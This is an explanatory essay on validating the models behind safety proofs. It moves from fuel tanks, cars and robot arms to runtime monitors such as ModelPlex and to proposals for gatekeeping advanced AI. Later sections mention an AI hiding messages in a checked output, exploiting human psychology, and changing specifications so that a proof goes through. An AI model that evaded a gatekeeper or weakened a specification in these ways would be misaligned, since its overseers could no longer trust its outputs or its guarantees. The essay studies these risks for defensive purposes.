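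Qin and colleagues choose an acceptable failure rate δ and then estimate the gap ε. Their method, conformal prediction, sorts the gaps from k runs by size and takes the one in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest gap. A new run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of a larger gap. With δ = 0.05 and fewer than 19 runs, the position is beyond the end of the list, so the method gives no limit.

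The 5% is an average over all the batches of runs that the engineers might have recorded. With 19 runs, the estimate is the largest gap they saw, and about 38% of such batches would produce an estimate that more than 5% of future runs exceed (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38). Qin and colleagues conclude that two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant whenever the estimate is at most ε, but that conclusion is too strong for a small batch. Large batches are more dependable. In their simulation of a simple car, an estimate from 3,000 runs held in 95.2% of further runs, close to the intended 95%.

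These percentages apply only to the conditions under which the engineers recorded the runs. Three hundred runs on dry asphalt put no limit on how often mismatches occur on ice, and more runs on dry asphalt wouldn't change that. Repeating a slalom five times at the same speed on the same airfield mainly shows how consistently the car behaves under those conditions.

When nobody knows how likely the various inputs are, for instance because an attacker may choose them, Qin and colleagues require the gap to stay small even for the worst input. Their method tests inputs at regular intervals and adds an allowance for the inputs in between. Suppose tests at 10 and 11 m per second both give a limit of 0.30 m on the gap, and the gap changes by at most 0.10 m for each extra metre per second. At 10.5 m per second, the gap can then be at most 0.35 m. But it can be hard to know how fast the gap can change.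 If the tyres lose their grip at 10.5 m per second, the allowance will be too small.

### Checking the conditions assumed in the proof

A model can match every measurement even though the proof relies on a false assumption. The proof for the pump assumes that the controller turns the pump off one moment after the switch registers. The controller takes three moments when it is busy with other tasks, but recordings of the fuel level on a quiet day won't show this delay.

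Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes that engineers write down the conditions a proof assumes and check them as part of validation. These include the order and timing of the system's steps, and physical limits such as delays and available energy. After an experiment, the engineers use the recordings to determine which conditions held. If these match the conditions in the proof, the proved property also holds for the real system. If they don't, the engineers revise the conditions or the model and repeat the proof.

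One of Muzy's examples is the controller of an industrial robot that picks up parts and puts them down. In every cycle, it reads its sensors, computes what to do and sends commands to the arm. A proof that it never misses a deadline could depend on the following conditions:

| Condition assumed in the proof | What to measure | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation finishes within the cycle. | computing time in each cycle | interruptions by other tasks |
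| Messages arrive within a set delay. | delay on the communication line | other traffic on the line |
| The steps always happen in the same order. | order of events in the log | tasks competing for the line |

The arm could follow the predicted path in a test even if some of these conditions failed, because one late command may make no visible difference. The same delay could matter when the arm is moving faster or a person is standing nearby.

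Muzy recommends checking the conditions over the whole run as well as in each cycle, because a slow deterioration can go unnoticed. Suppose the computation must finish within 10 milliseconds, and it takes 8 milliseconds at first and 0.001 milliseconds longer each cycle. In a test of 1,000 cycles, it never takes more than 9 milliseconds, but the controller starts missing its deadline soon after cycle 2,000.

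The framework is still conceptual. Muzy provides no software for it and describes the examples as illustrations rather than experiments. The claim that a property carries over once the conditions match also depends on how well the experiment tested those conditions, since a condition that held for 1,000 cycles may fail later. And engineers can check only the conditions that somebody has thought to list, which would probably not have included the padlock at Buncefield.

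### Situations that nobody has tested

A single reliable recording outside the model's predictions refutes conformance, but no finite number of recordings within them can prove it for a physical system without further assumptions. A car's speed, position and heading, for example, can vary continuously, so there are always values between the tested ones. Rausch and Oehlerking note that engineers can, however, construct a finite set of tests that proves conformance for a purely digital system with a known maximum number of states.

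The usual measures of thoroughness in software testing don't solve this problem, because they count how many of a program's branches the tests have exercised. The model of the DLR car has no branches, so by that standard a single drive would test it completely.

Engineers can look for the tests that a model is most likely to fail. Rausch and Oehlerking tried this with a detailed simulator in place of the real car. They built a simple model that covered 32 extreme versions of three manoeuvres, combining the highest and lowest values of settings such as speed and duration. They then ran 500 random tests of each manoeuvre, and another 500 chosen by an optimisation program that used earlier results to predict which tests the model would come closest to failing. Neither set of tests found a mismatch, but the program's tests came closer to one.

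The extreme version of the lane change that came closest to leaving the reachable set took 12 seconds, the longest time allowed, although one would expect the 4-second version to be harder.

Rausch and Oehlerking also use past test results to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen new test would fail. This gives engineers a target, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how similar the results of neighbouring tests are. By changing only this assumption, an engineer can get any value between 0 and 1 from the same tests. Rausch and Oehlerking think the assumption should come from the physics of the system, and that society will have to agree on how much testing is enough, probably through a technical standard. Engineers can also keep comparing the model with sensor data while the car is in use, to detect mismatches in untested situations as they occur.

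## Checking the model while the system runs

A *runtime monitor* checks, during operation, whether observed behaviour fits the model or the requirement. The simplest kind checks the requirement itself, so it raises an alarm only when the tank overflows. Ordinary software can often recover after detecting an error, but a fuel spill can't be undone. A useful monitor has to react earlier, and engineers need to know which condition it should check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives that condition from the safety proof and proves that it is sufficient.

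### From a safety proof to a monitor

Their running example is a water tank whose controller sets the net inflow, which is negative when the tank drains. Let x be the level, m the capacity and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The controller may choose any flow f such that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

With a capacity of 10 units, a level of 8 and a decision at least every 0.5 seconds, the inflow can be at most (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 units per second. ModelPlex turns such a model into a monitor in five steps:

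1. *Prove the model safe.* At the highest permitted inflow, the tank gains at most (m − x)/ε × ε = m − x before the next decision. This is exactly the room that was left, so the level never exceeds m.
2. *Write a formula that relates two successive observations.* The formula is true if some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one.
3. *Reduce the formula to arithmetic, with a proof.* The formula still contains a differential equation, which is impractical to solve inside a running controller. The theorem prover KeYmaera X simplifies it and proves that any pair of observations that passes the arithmetic check also satisfies the original formula.
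4. *Compile the arithmetic* into a program that runs alongside the controller.
5. *Switch to a safe fallback*, such as draining the tank, whenever a check fails.

For the tank, let x⁺ be the new level and t the time since the last decision. Step 3 then produces these conditions:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

An engineer could write the monitor by hand but could easily make mistakes. The model resets its clock to 0 in every cycle. If the engineer copied this into the monitor as "t = 0", the monitor would reject almost every normal observation. The engineer might also check that the level isn't negative at the end of a cycle but forget to check the beginning.

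All the slow reasoning happens before the system runs. The check on the tank controller's decisions has only 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and a similar check for a car's speed-limit controller has 163. Rounding errors could let a bad value through, so the monitor calculates with small ranges instead of single numbers. Rounding can then cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. The 2016 work did not include a proof that step 4, the translation into machine code, is correct, but a later tool called VeriPhy can provide one.

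The model specifies only the range of permitted flows, so the real controller can use any filling strategy, including one produced by machine learning. Nobody has to verify that strategy, because the monitor checks each of the controller's decisions.

### The three monitors

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which answer different questions at different points in the control cycle.

| Monitor | When it runs | Question | Example in the tank |
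|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | at the start of a cycle, before the controller decides | Can the model explain the change since the last observation? | The level was 8 and the inflow was 3 for 0.5 seconds, so the level should now be 9.5. |
| Controller monitor | after the decision, before the valves move | Does the model permit this decision? | At a level of 8, the controller asks for an inflow of 5. The limit is 4, so the fallback takes over. |
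| Prediction monitor | after the decision, before the valves move | Will the system stay safe until the next cycle even if reality differs somewhat from the model? | At a level of 8, the controller asks for an inflow of 4, but up to 0.4 more could enter unnoticed. |

In the last case, the controller monitor would accept the inflow of 4. But the real inflow could be 4.4, which would take the level to 8 + 4.4 × 0.5 = 10.2 and overflow the tank. The model monitor would detect the extra 0.2 units only at the next reading, after the spill. The prediction monitor subtracts the possible disturbance from the limit and accepts an inflow of at most 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so the level reaches 10 at most.

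The model monitor also needs some tolerance. If it required a level of exactly 9.5 in the first example, every ripple would trigger the fallback. With an allowance of 0.4 units per second in either direction, the monitor accepts any level from 9.3 to 9.7.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the model and controller monitors on a simulated tank whose controller made a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with draining. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the simulation added a small inflow that the model didn't include. The controller's decisions were correct this time, so a monitor that checked only those decisions would have missed the problem. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

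### What a passed check guarantees

Suppose the system starts in a state that the safety proof covers, and the model monitor has passed every pair of observations since. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is then safe at the latest observation. If the prediction monitor also passes, the system stays safe until the next one, including the moments between readings. This is a guarantee about the current run, not about every run the system could ever have. It also depends on several assumptions, each of which could be false for a real tank:

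| Assumption | In the tank | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors are right. | The gauge shows the true level. | A gauge that always reads 0.5 too low passes every check, and the tank overflows at a reading of 9.5. |
| The disturbance has a known limit. | At most 0.4 units per second enter unnoticed. | With an extra 1.0, a permitted inflow of 3.6 takes the level from 8 to 10.3. |
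| The checks come on time. | The monitor runs at least every 0.5 seconds. | With a total inflow of 4, a delay of 0.1 seconds takes the level from 8 to 10.4. |
| The fallback is itself safe. | The drain removes 1 unit per second, more than the 0.4 that could enter. | With a blocked drain, a full tank keeps rising. |

Comparing successive readings can't reveal the faulty gauge in the first row, because its readings rise by the right amount each time and only their starting point is wrong.

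The fallback is more dependable against a bad decision than against a wrong model, because the monitor can discard a bad decision before the valves move but can detect a mismatch with the model only after it has affected the level. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback would have preserved safety if it had taken over at the start of the violation and the system had then followed the model. But by the time the monitor detects the violation, that moment has passed and the system has already departed from the model. Detection is early enough only if the system still has a safety margin and the disturbance stays within its limit. Without such a limit, the monitor can still trigger the fallback at the first bad reading, but this isn't guaranteed to keep the system safe.

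A safe fallback is also harder to find for some machines than for a tank. The 2018 work uses two aeroplanes flying at constant speed, so the pilot can't stop. The safe manoeuvre is to fly in a circle, and the proof has to show that the pilot starts it while the circle is still clear of the other aeroplane's path.

### Monitoring with imperfect sensors

The original method assumes the monitor can read every variable the model changes. Real sensors give only approximate values, so the 2018 extension assumes each reading is within a known distance of the true value. The monitor then checks whether the model allows any possible true value near the old reading to lead to one near the new reading.

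Suppose the gauge is accurate to 0.1 units and shows 8.0, so the true level is between 7.9 and 8.1. After half a second at an inflow of 3 units per second, the true level should be between 9.4 and 9.6, and the gauge should show between 9.3 and 9.7. The monitor accepts any reading in that range because at least one possible true level could produce it.

The controller has to be stricter and choose a flow that is safe for every true level consistent with the reading. It must therefore assume the tank already holds 8.1 units, which lowers the largest permitted inflow from 4 to at most 3.8, before any allowance for disturbance.

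Checking only pairs of readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose both valves are closed, so the level should stay constant, and the gauge shows 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. Two readings of the same level can differ by up to 0.2, so each pair passes. To catch the drift, the extended monitor keeps a running estimate of the true levels that fit all the readings so far:

| Reading | True levels that fit this reading | True levels that fit all readings so far |
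|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| 5.1 | 5.0 to 5.2 | 5.0 to 5.1 |
| 5.2 | 5.1 to 5.3 | 5.1 only |
| 5.3 | 5.2 to 5.4 | none |

The fourth reading triggers the alarm. The alarm doesn't show whether water is leaking into the tank or the gauge is failing, but the fallback makes sense in both cases.

Mitsch and Platzer tested these monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error in the tank simulation, 94% of the steps the monitor passed fit the model, and it passed 93% of the steps that fit. The theorem guarantees that a passed step is safe, not that the monitor detects every deviation, so the missed deviations don't contradict it.

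### Monitors on a robotic arm

Engineers can also monitor formal requirements directly, without a model of the physics. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues did this for a robotic arm that grasps the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pulls it closer (*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, 2022). They wrote 20 requirements in FRET's controlled English and built monitors for eight of them. The monitors checked log files after each test, so they could not have stopped the arm, but the same checks could run live.

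For a requirement of the form "always A", such a monitor can report a violation as soon as A is false. While A holds, it can report only "satisfied so far" until the run ends, because the next event might violate the requirement.

The team tested the arm in a simulator and then on a physical test bed, where a second arm held a 3D-printed nozzle. Two requirements that had held in simulation failed on the hardware:

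| Requirement | Reason for the failure on the test bed | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 m. | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull. | between 0.2 and 0.5 m |
| Grip the target with a force of 180 N. | This is the gripper's maximum, which it couldn't always reach. | between 100 and 180 N |

The monitors exposed a problem with the simulator as well as with the requirements, since the simulated arm could do things that the real one couldn't. Loosening the grip requirement was probably right, because a machine is unlikely to apply exactly its maximum force every time. But changing a requirement to match the hardware removes the violation even if the hardware was at fault. The AP-003c team did something similar when it rewrote the autopilot requirement to fit the design. Farrell and colleagues based the new force range on experiments and the new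 distance on similar real cases. This is better than copying what this arm did, but neither the experiments nor the earlier cases show what a mission in orbit would need.

The team also set the grip to 40 N on purpose. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for both requirements reported violations. This shows that the monitors can detect a fault their designers had chosen, which is useful but modest evidence.

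One of the monitors is stricter than the FRETISH requirement it is based on. In English, the requirement is that the camera's point cloud, a set of measured points in space, shall not be empty. Like the engine controller's requirements, the FRETISH version specifies no timing and so means "eventually", which means a single non-empty point cloud would satisfy it. The monitor checks that the point cloud is never empty, which is surely what the team meant. In a later overview, Farrell and colleagues say that they constructed the monitors by hand. That may explain why this one has the intended meaning, since an automatic translation would have kept the weaker one.

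### Recent work on vehicles

ModelPlex has so far had more success in simulators than on roads. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied a hand-built version of it to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used in real vehicles. A detailed steering model was too hard to prove anything about, so Ishii used a simpler one. It allows any steering and acceleration within limits that still bring the car close enough to a target point at a suitable speed.

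A program then checked recordings of simulated drives in Shinjuku, Tokyo, to see whether Autoware had stayed within those limits. In two simulators, the car reached its target to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m per second in speed. Because a simulator supplied the physics, these figures show how closely Autoware's software follows the proved model, but not how closely a real car would.

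The simulator in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* fitted the model much less well. The 2025 study tested a neural network that drives a car, with a safety mechanism that restricts the network only while the observed behaviour matches the model. In early experiments, the behaviour differed so much from the model that the mechanism would have been off in most situations. The researchers therefore dropped the full model check and tested only whether the car's state satisfied the proof's *invariant*, a condition that every run of the model preserves.

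This keeps the mechanism switched on but gives up much of the guarantee. If the car doesn't follow the model, it may satisfy the invariant now and violate it a moment later. For the tank, the invariant is that the level is between 0 and 10, so checking it alone wouldn't reveal a problem until the tank overflowed.

Computing power, at least, does not seem to be an obstacle to checking a system while it runs. *SENTIL* (2026) reports a monitor that checked 60 safety specifications in a real autonomous vehicle during a two-hour, 87 km drive on public roads. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and used less than 4 watts. The monitor checked requirements written in a temporal logic with probabilities, but did not test whether the car matched a proved model.

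### Does a monitor only move the problem?

A monitor's conditions come from the same model as the proof, so if the model is wrong, the monitor is wrong too. A sceptic could therefore say that monitoring only moves the modelling problem from the proof to the monitor.

This is partly true, but the monitor reduces what engineers have to assume. The proof about the tank would otherwise be useful only if the inflow matched the controller's commands for as long as the tank was in service. With the monitor, engineers need to be right only about how far the inflow can differ from the command until the next check. Conformance testing before deployment can help them estimate that limit, and if a later reading falls outside it, they know to revise the model. But they can't make the limit very large to be safe. At a level of 8, an allowance of 4 units per second would prevent the controller from filling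 the tank.

The monitor still can't detect a hazard that affects none of the variables in the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that quantities irrelevant to the model can change freely without weakening the guarantee, and give the temperature of the water in a tank as an example. If the tank held petrol instead, a rising temperature could create a fire risk without the monitor detecting a violation. The theorem would still be true, because it only covers overflow.

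Some unmodelled faults show up indirectly. If a forgotten pipe feeds the tank, the level rises faster than the model allows. At Buncefield, a monitor that compared the inflow with the gauge would probably have raised an alarm soon after 03:05, when petrol was still flowing in but the reading had stopped rising. The dropped lever on the high-level switch, however, changed no reading until the fuel reached the switch. By then the gauge was stuck, so it could not reveal that the switch had failed to respond.

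Even when someone has foreseen a hazard, a monitor cannot check for it without a measurement. One requirement for the grasping robot is that the target be motionless before the arm touches it. This held in every test because nobody set the target moving, and the team built no monitor for it. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in orbit would need a way to tell whether its target is moving.

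## Whether the method extends to advanced AI in open environments

An engineer can list everything that matters about a fuel tank and decide what to measure, but nobody has such a list for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company's purchasing, because its effects depend on people, markets and other software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes using models, requirements and proofs to make advanced AI safe, arguing that testing alone can't justify high confidence. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

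The proposal has three parts, and the first two correspond to M and R in the proof about the pump:

- *World model:* a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- *Safety specification:* a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier:* a program that provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

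The guarantee can be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should also err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen. The model premise therefore still applies, but to a much larger system.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system's internal workings. Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. This answers one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has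 billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to analyze. A gatekeeper doesn't need to analyze them, just as the controller monitor on the water tank can check each decision regardless of how the controller made it.

### Where the world model would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary). They discuss four ways to build one:

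| Method | Level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write it by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. | 4 or 5 | may be impossible for people, economies or ecosystems |
| A language model writes it as a program that includes probabilities. | 2, 3 or possibly 4 | making its predictions accurate |
| A program learns many possible models from data and gives each a probability. | 2, or 4 after further checks | exact calculation takes too long |
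| Researchers prove that it follows from the laws of physics. | 4 | enormous amounts of computation |

At level 3, human experts audit the whole model. At level 2, they can at least test whether it gives enough weight to published scientific models. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

The model also has to represent its own uncertainty. This is *Bayesian* if the modeller can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and *Knightian* if the modeller can list them but has no basis for assigning probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, the verifier must check the worst case. For example, if customers draw fuel from the tank whenever they like, the model can allow any draw from 0 to 1 unit per moment, and the proof must then hold for every pattern of draws. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this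 way, because a model that accurately predicted people would amount to a general AI.

They also give a simple calculation for a model that may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps, then the real system is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. For ε = 0.000001, it is 99.9%. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, justifying the smaller ε with 95% confidence would take about three million independent steps without a mismatch, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which is one of their reasons for not relying on tests. So they can't use tests to establish ε either, unless they have some other reason to think the conditions will stay the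 same.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because its supporters now have to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives reasons to think they can't show that the model is accurate enough. Biology has no complete set of rules for predicting what a new molecule will do in a body, and people are harder still to predict. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure a body or a city in enough detail to apply them.

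Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and offer three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is true if the uncertainty is estimated honestly, but the people who fitted the switch at Buncefield were sure of their mistaken understanding of the padlock.

Another reply is that an AI dangerous enough to worry about would show that accurate models are possible, because it must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a plan can succeed with an accurate model of a single route to its goal, so the AI's success wouldn't show that anyone can model every route to harm, as a safety proof requires.

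The remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where others can examine them. That seems right and is a good reason to write such models, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true.

Omohundro also replies to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineering disciplines have models based on it. Critics answer that engineers use different approximations for each problem and usually fit them to measurements, so there is no general way to model a larger system from its particles. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, agree with the critics that perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

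### Two proposals for DNA machines

In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark suggested building DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine would have to prove each sequence safe for humans, and said such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters have since described two versions that don't require them.

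In Omohundro's version, a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences. The proof has to show only that the machine never makes anything else, even if a hostile AI sends the orders. This turns a question about biology into one about comparing sequences and preventing tampering, which engineers have a realistic chance of answering. But the board still has to decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

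Nora Ammann, another co-author, proposes a test that still models some of the biology. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a program could model each protein that the virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, the sequence passes. Because the model is cautious, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a bacterium that produces a toxin, or a virus that kills wheat, could pass the test.

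### Which replies work outside a plant

Ammann's general reply to the critics is that a model can be cautious without being exact. For example, the models of the water tank and the DLR test car include limits on disturbance. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find limits that are both true and narrow enough for a proof in the cases that matter.

For example, someone who reads a chatbot's answer could then do anything a person can do. If the world model allows all of these actions, some of its traces will end with the reader hurting someone, so the verifier will reject every answer. To exclude those traces, the modeller needs a reliable claim about how people respond to what they read. Nobody has yet shown how to make such a claim for people in general.

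Ammann largely accepts this and recommends *restricted domains*. On this view, the method is a poor fit for chatbots, or for anything that depends on what particular individuals do, but it suits electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Many such narrow applications could together protect much critical infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is important.

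This complaint has some merit. Some of the systems Ammann wants to contain may be able to exploit human psychology, and there is no model of human psychology to verify them against. Such a system must therefore never talk to people. It could, for instance, be allowed to output only a schedule for power stations, which a gatekeeper can check. Ammann adds that the schedule could contain a hidden message, and suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many useful problems have more than one good answer. The protection also lasts only as long as everybody who has such a system keeps it behind a gatekeeper, and no proof about the power grid can ensure that they do.

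Omohundro's main reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep a chip's behaviour predictable, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary chip. This is convincing for systems that people build from scratch, but an AI agent on the internet acts on systems that other people built. Suppose an old database server has an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. A proof that the agent never triggers the bug needs a model of the server that includes the bug. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier, because the program's own code contains most of what the proof needs.

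Supporters also rely on monitoring, with a simple backup system that takes over when observations don't match the world model. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, which is far easier than proving safety for years ahead. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, because the water tank's monitor connects the proof to the actual tank. Still, the need for monitoring shows that "guaranteed" means less here than most readers would assume.

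Monitoring works for a tank because the drain is a safe fallback and the level changes slowly. An open environment may have no equivalent. If an AI agent has published a password or persuaded somebody to send money, the backup system can stop it from doing so again, but it can't undo what happened. Supporters would have to show that the monitor can detect such an action before it takes effect, which again requires a good model of the action's consequences.

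### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, designed the programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme's three parts would fund tools, machine learning and applications.

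In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second phase of the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. He had already concluded that he would probably not select any team. ARIA said its belief in the programme's vision had not changed.

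Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* repeats the point about faster progress and reports that £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to tools instead. The second reason for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application.

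Neither reason for the new order concerns the accuracy of world models, and the programme still funds research on models that combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It also plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the new order postpones the hardest test, because in cybersecurity the system to model is mostly software, which people can read and run. Ammann says it is an open question how quickly the methods can spread to other fields, and the programme ends in late 2027.

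The loss of the political aim matters to the original argument because, if a restricted AI is safe because it acts only through a gatekeeper, somebody has to make sure that other AI systems also act only through gatekeepers.

The new plan also states that when AI can write proofs cheaply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore funds ways to help people write and audit these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. This resembles the argument about user intent in Lahiri's work on AI-written software, but applies to the model as well as the requirement.

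### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that verifying even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely by itself. The proof has 13 million lines. The theorem can be stated in one line and is about whole numbers, so no model had to match a physical system.

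The next month, the company and its partner Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. By comparison, experts had spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system.

The researchers based the formal requirements on existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, or running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Each requirement is that for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An input of about that size has over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many for fuzzing to try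 them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length.

The attempt also found bugs, as attempts at proof often do. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it found hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. Claude wrote fixes for such bugs.

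EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the result. Each one leaves room for a different failure:

| What the proofs cover | Example of a failure they don't rule out |
|---|---|
| normal exit | the program exits normally with a wrong answer |
| 239 test programs | a fault in a function that none of them uses |
| inputs under 64 MB | a crash on a larger file |
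| one thread at a time | two threads changing the same data |
| a model of a RISC-V chip and of Linux | a chip that behaves differently from the model |

The first row is the requirement premise. A program that controls the fuel pump could satisfy the requirement "exits normally" on every input without ever stopping the pump. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults like this, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automatic tools are built to detect, so proving that a program never crashes doesn't help much against them.

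Claude could prove more when somebody had already written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Most software has no such standard. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a partial substitute that applies when code is translated from one language to another. A program uses the original code to generate the requirement that the translation behave the same way. Nobody has to write the requirement by hand, but a faithful translation also keeps any mistake in the original.

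The last row is the model premise. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do assume that the chip behaves as modeled. RISC-V is relatively easy to model, but most deployed computers use other designs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, which is much more common and harder to model. A proof for one chip doesn't carry over to the other, because the compiled code is different.

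The software around a proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing another verified version of zlib, written in Lean. The proof didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and the author found a memory error there. An audit by the Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind one proof about a RISC-V system, including that its authors correctly translated the official description of the chip's instructions.

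People can list these gaps and close them one at a time, for example by verifying the runtime or comparing the modelled chip with a real one on millions of instructions. This makes cybersecurity a sensible place to start, but it also means that success there is only weak evidence about hospitals or economies.

### What happens when AI writes the model too

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal job for AI because it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense. The checker will reject an invalid proof, and the AI will have to try again. No such checker exists for the model or the requirement, and an AI that has to produce a proof has a reason to change them.

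*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example in which researchers asked an AI model to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The condition could therefore never hold, which made the false statement provable. The trigger check described earlier would catch this error, but not a condition that is merely too narrow.

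AI-written models of real systems have a similar weakness. In another test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of a well-known paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. Claude's model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code. The formal models written by the leading AI models in that test scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real software.

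Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a stake in the job seeming difficult. Newer AI models will probably do better. But the researchers could measure the 46% only because they had Etcd's code and could run it. If an AI wrote a world model of how patients respond to medical advice, its auditors would have to compare the model with how real patients respond.
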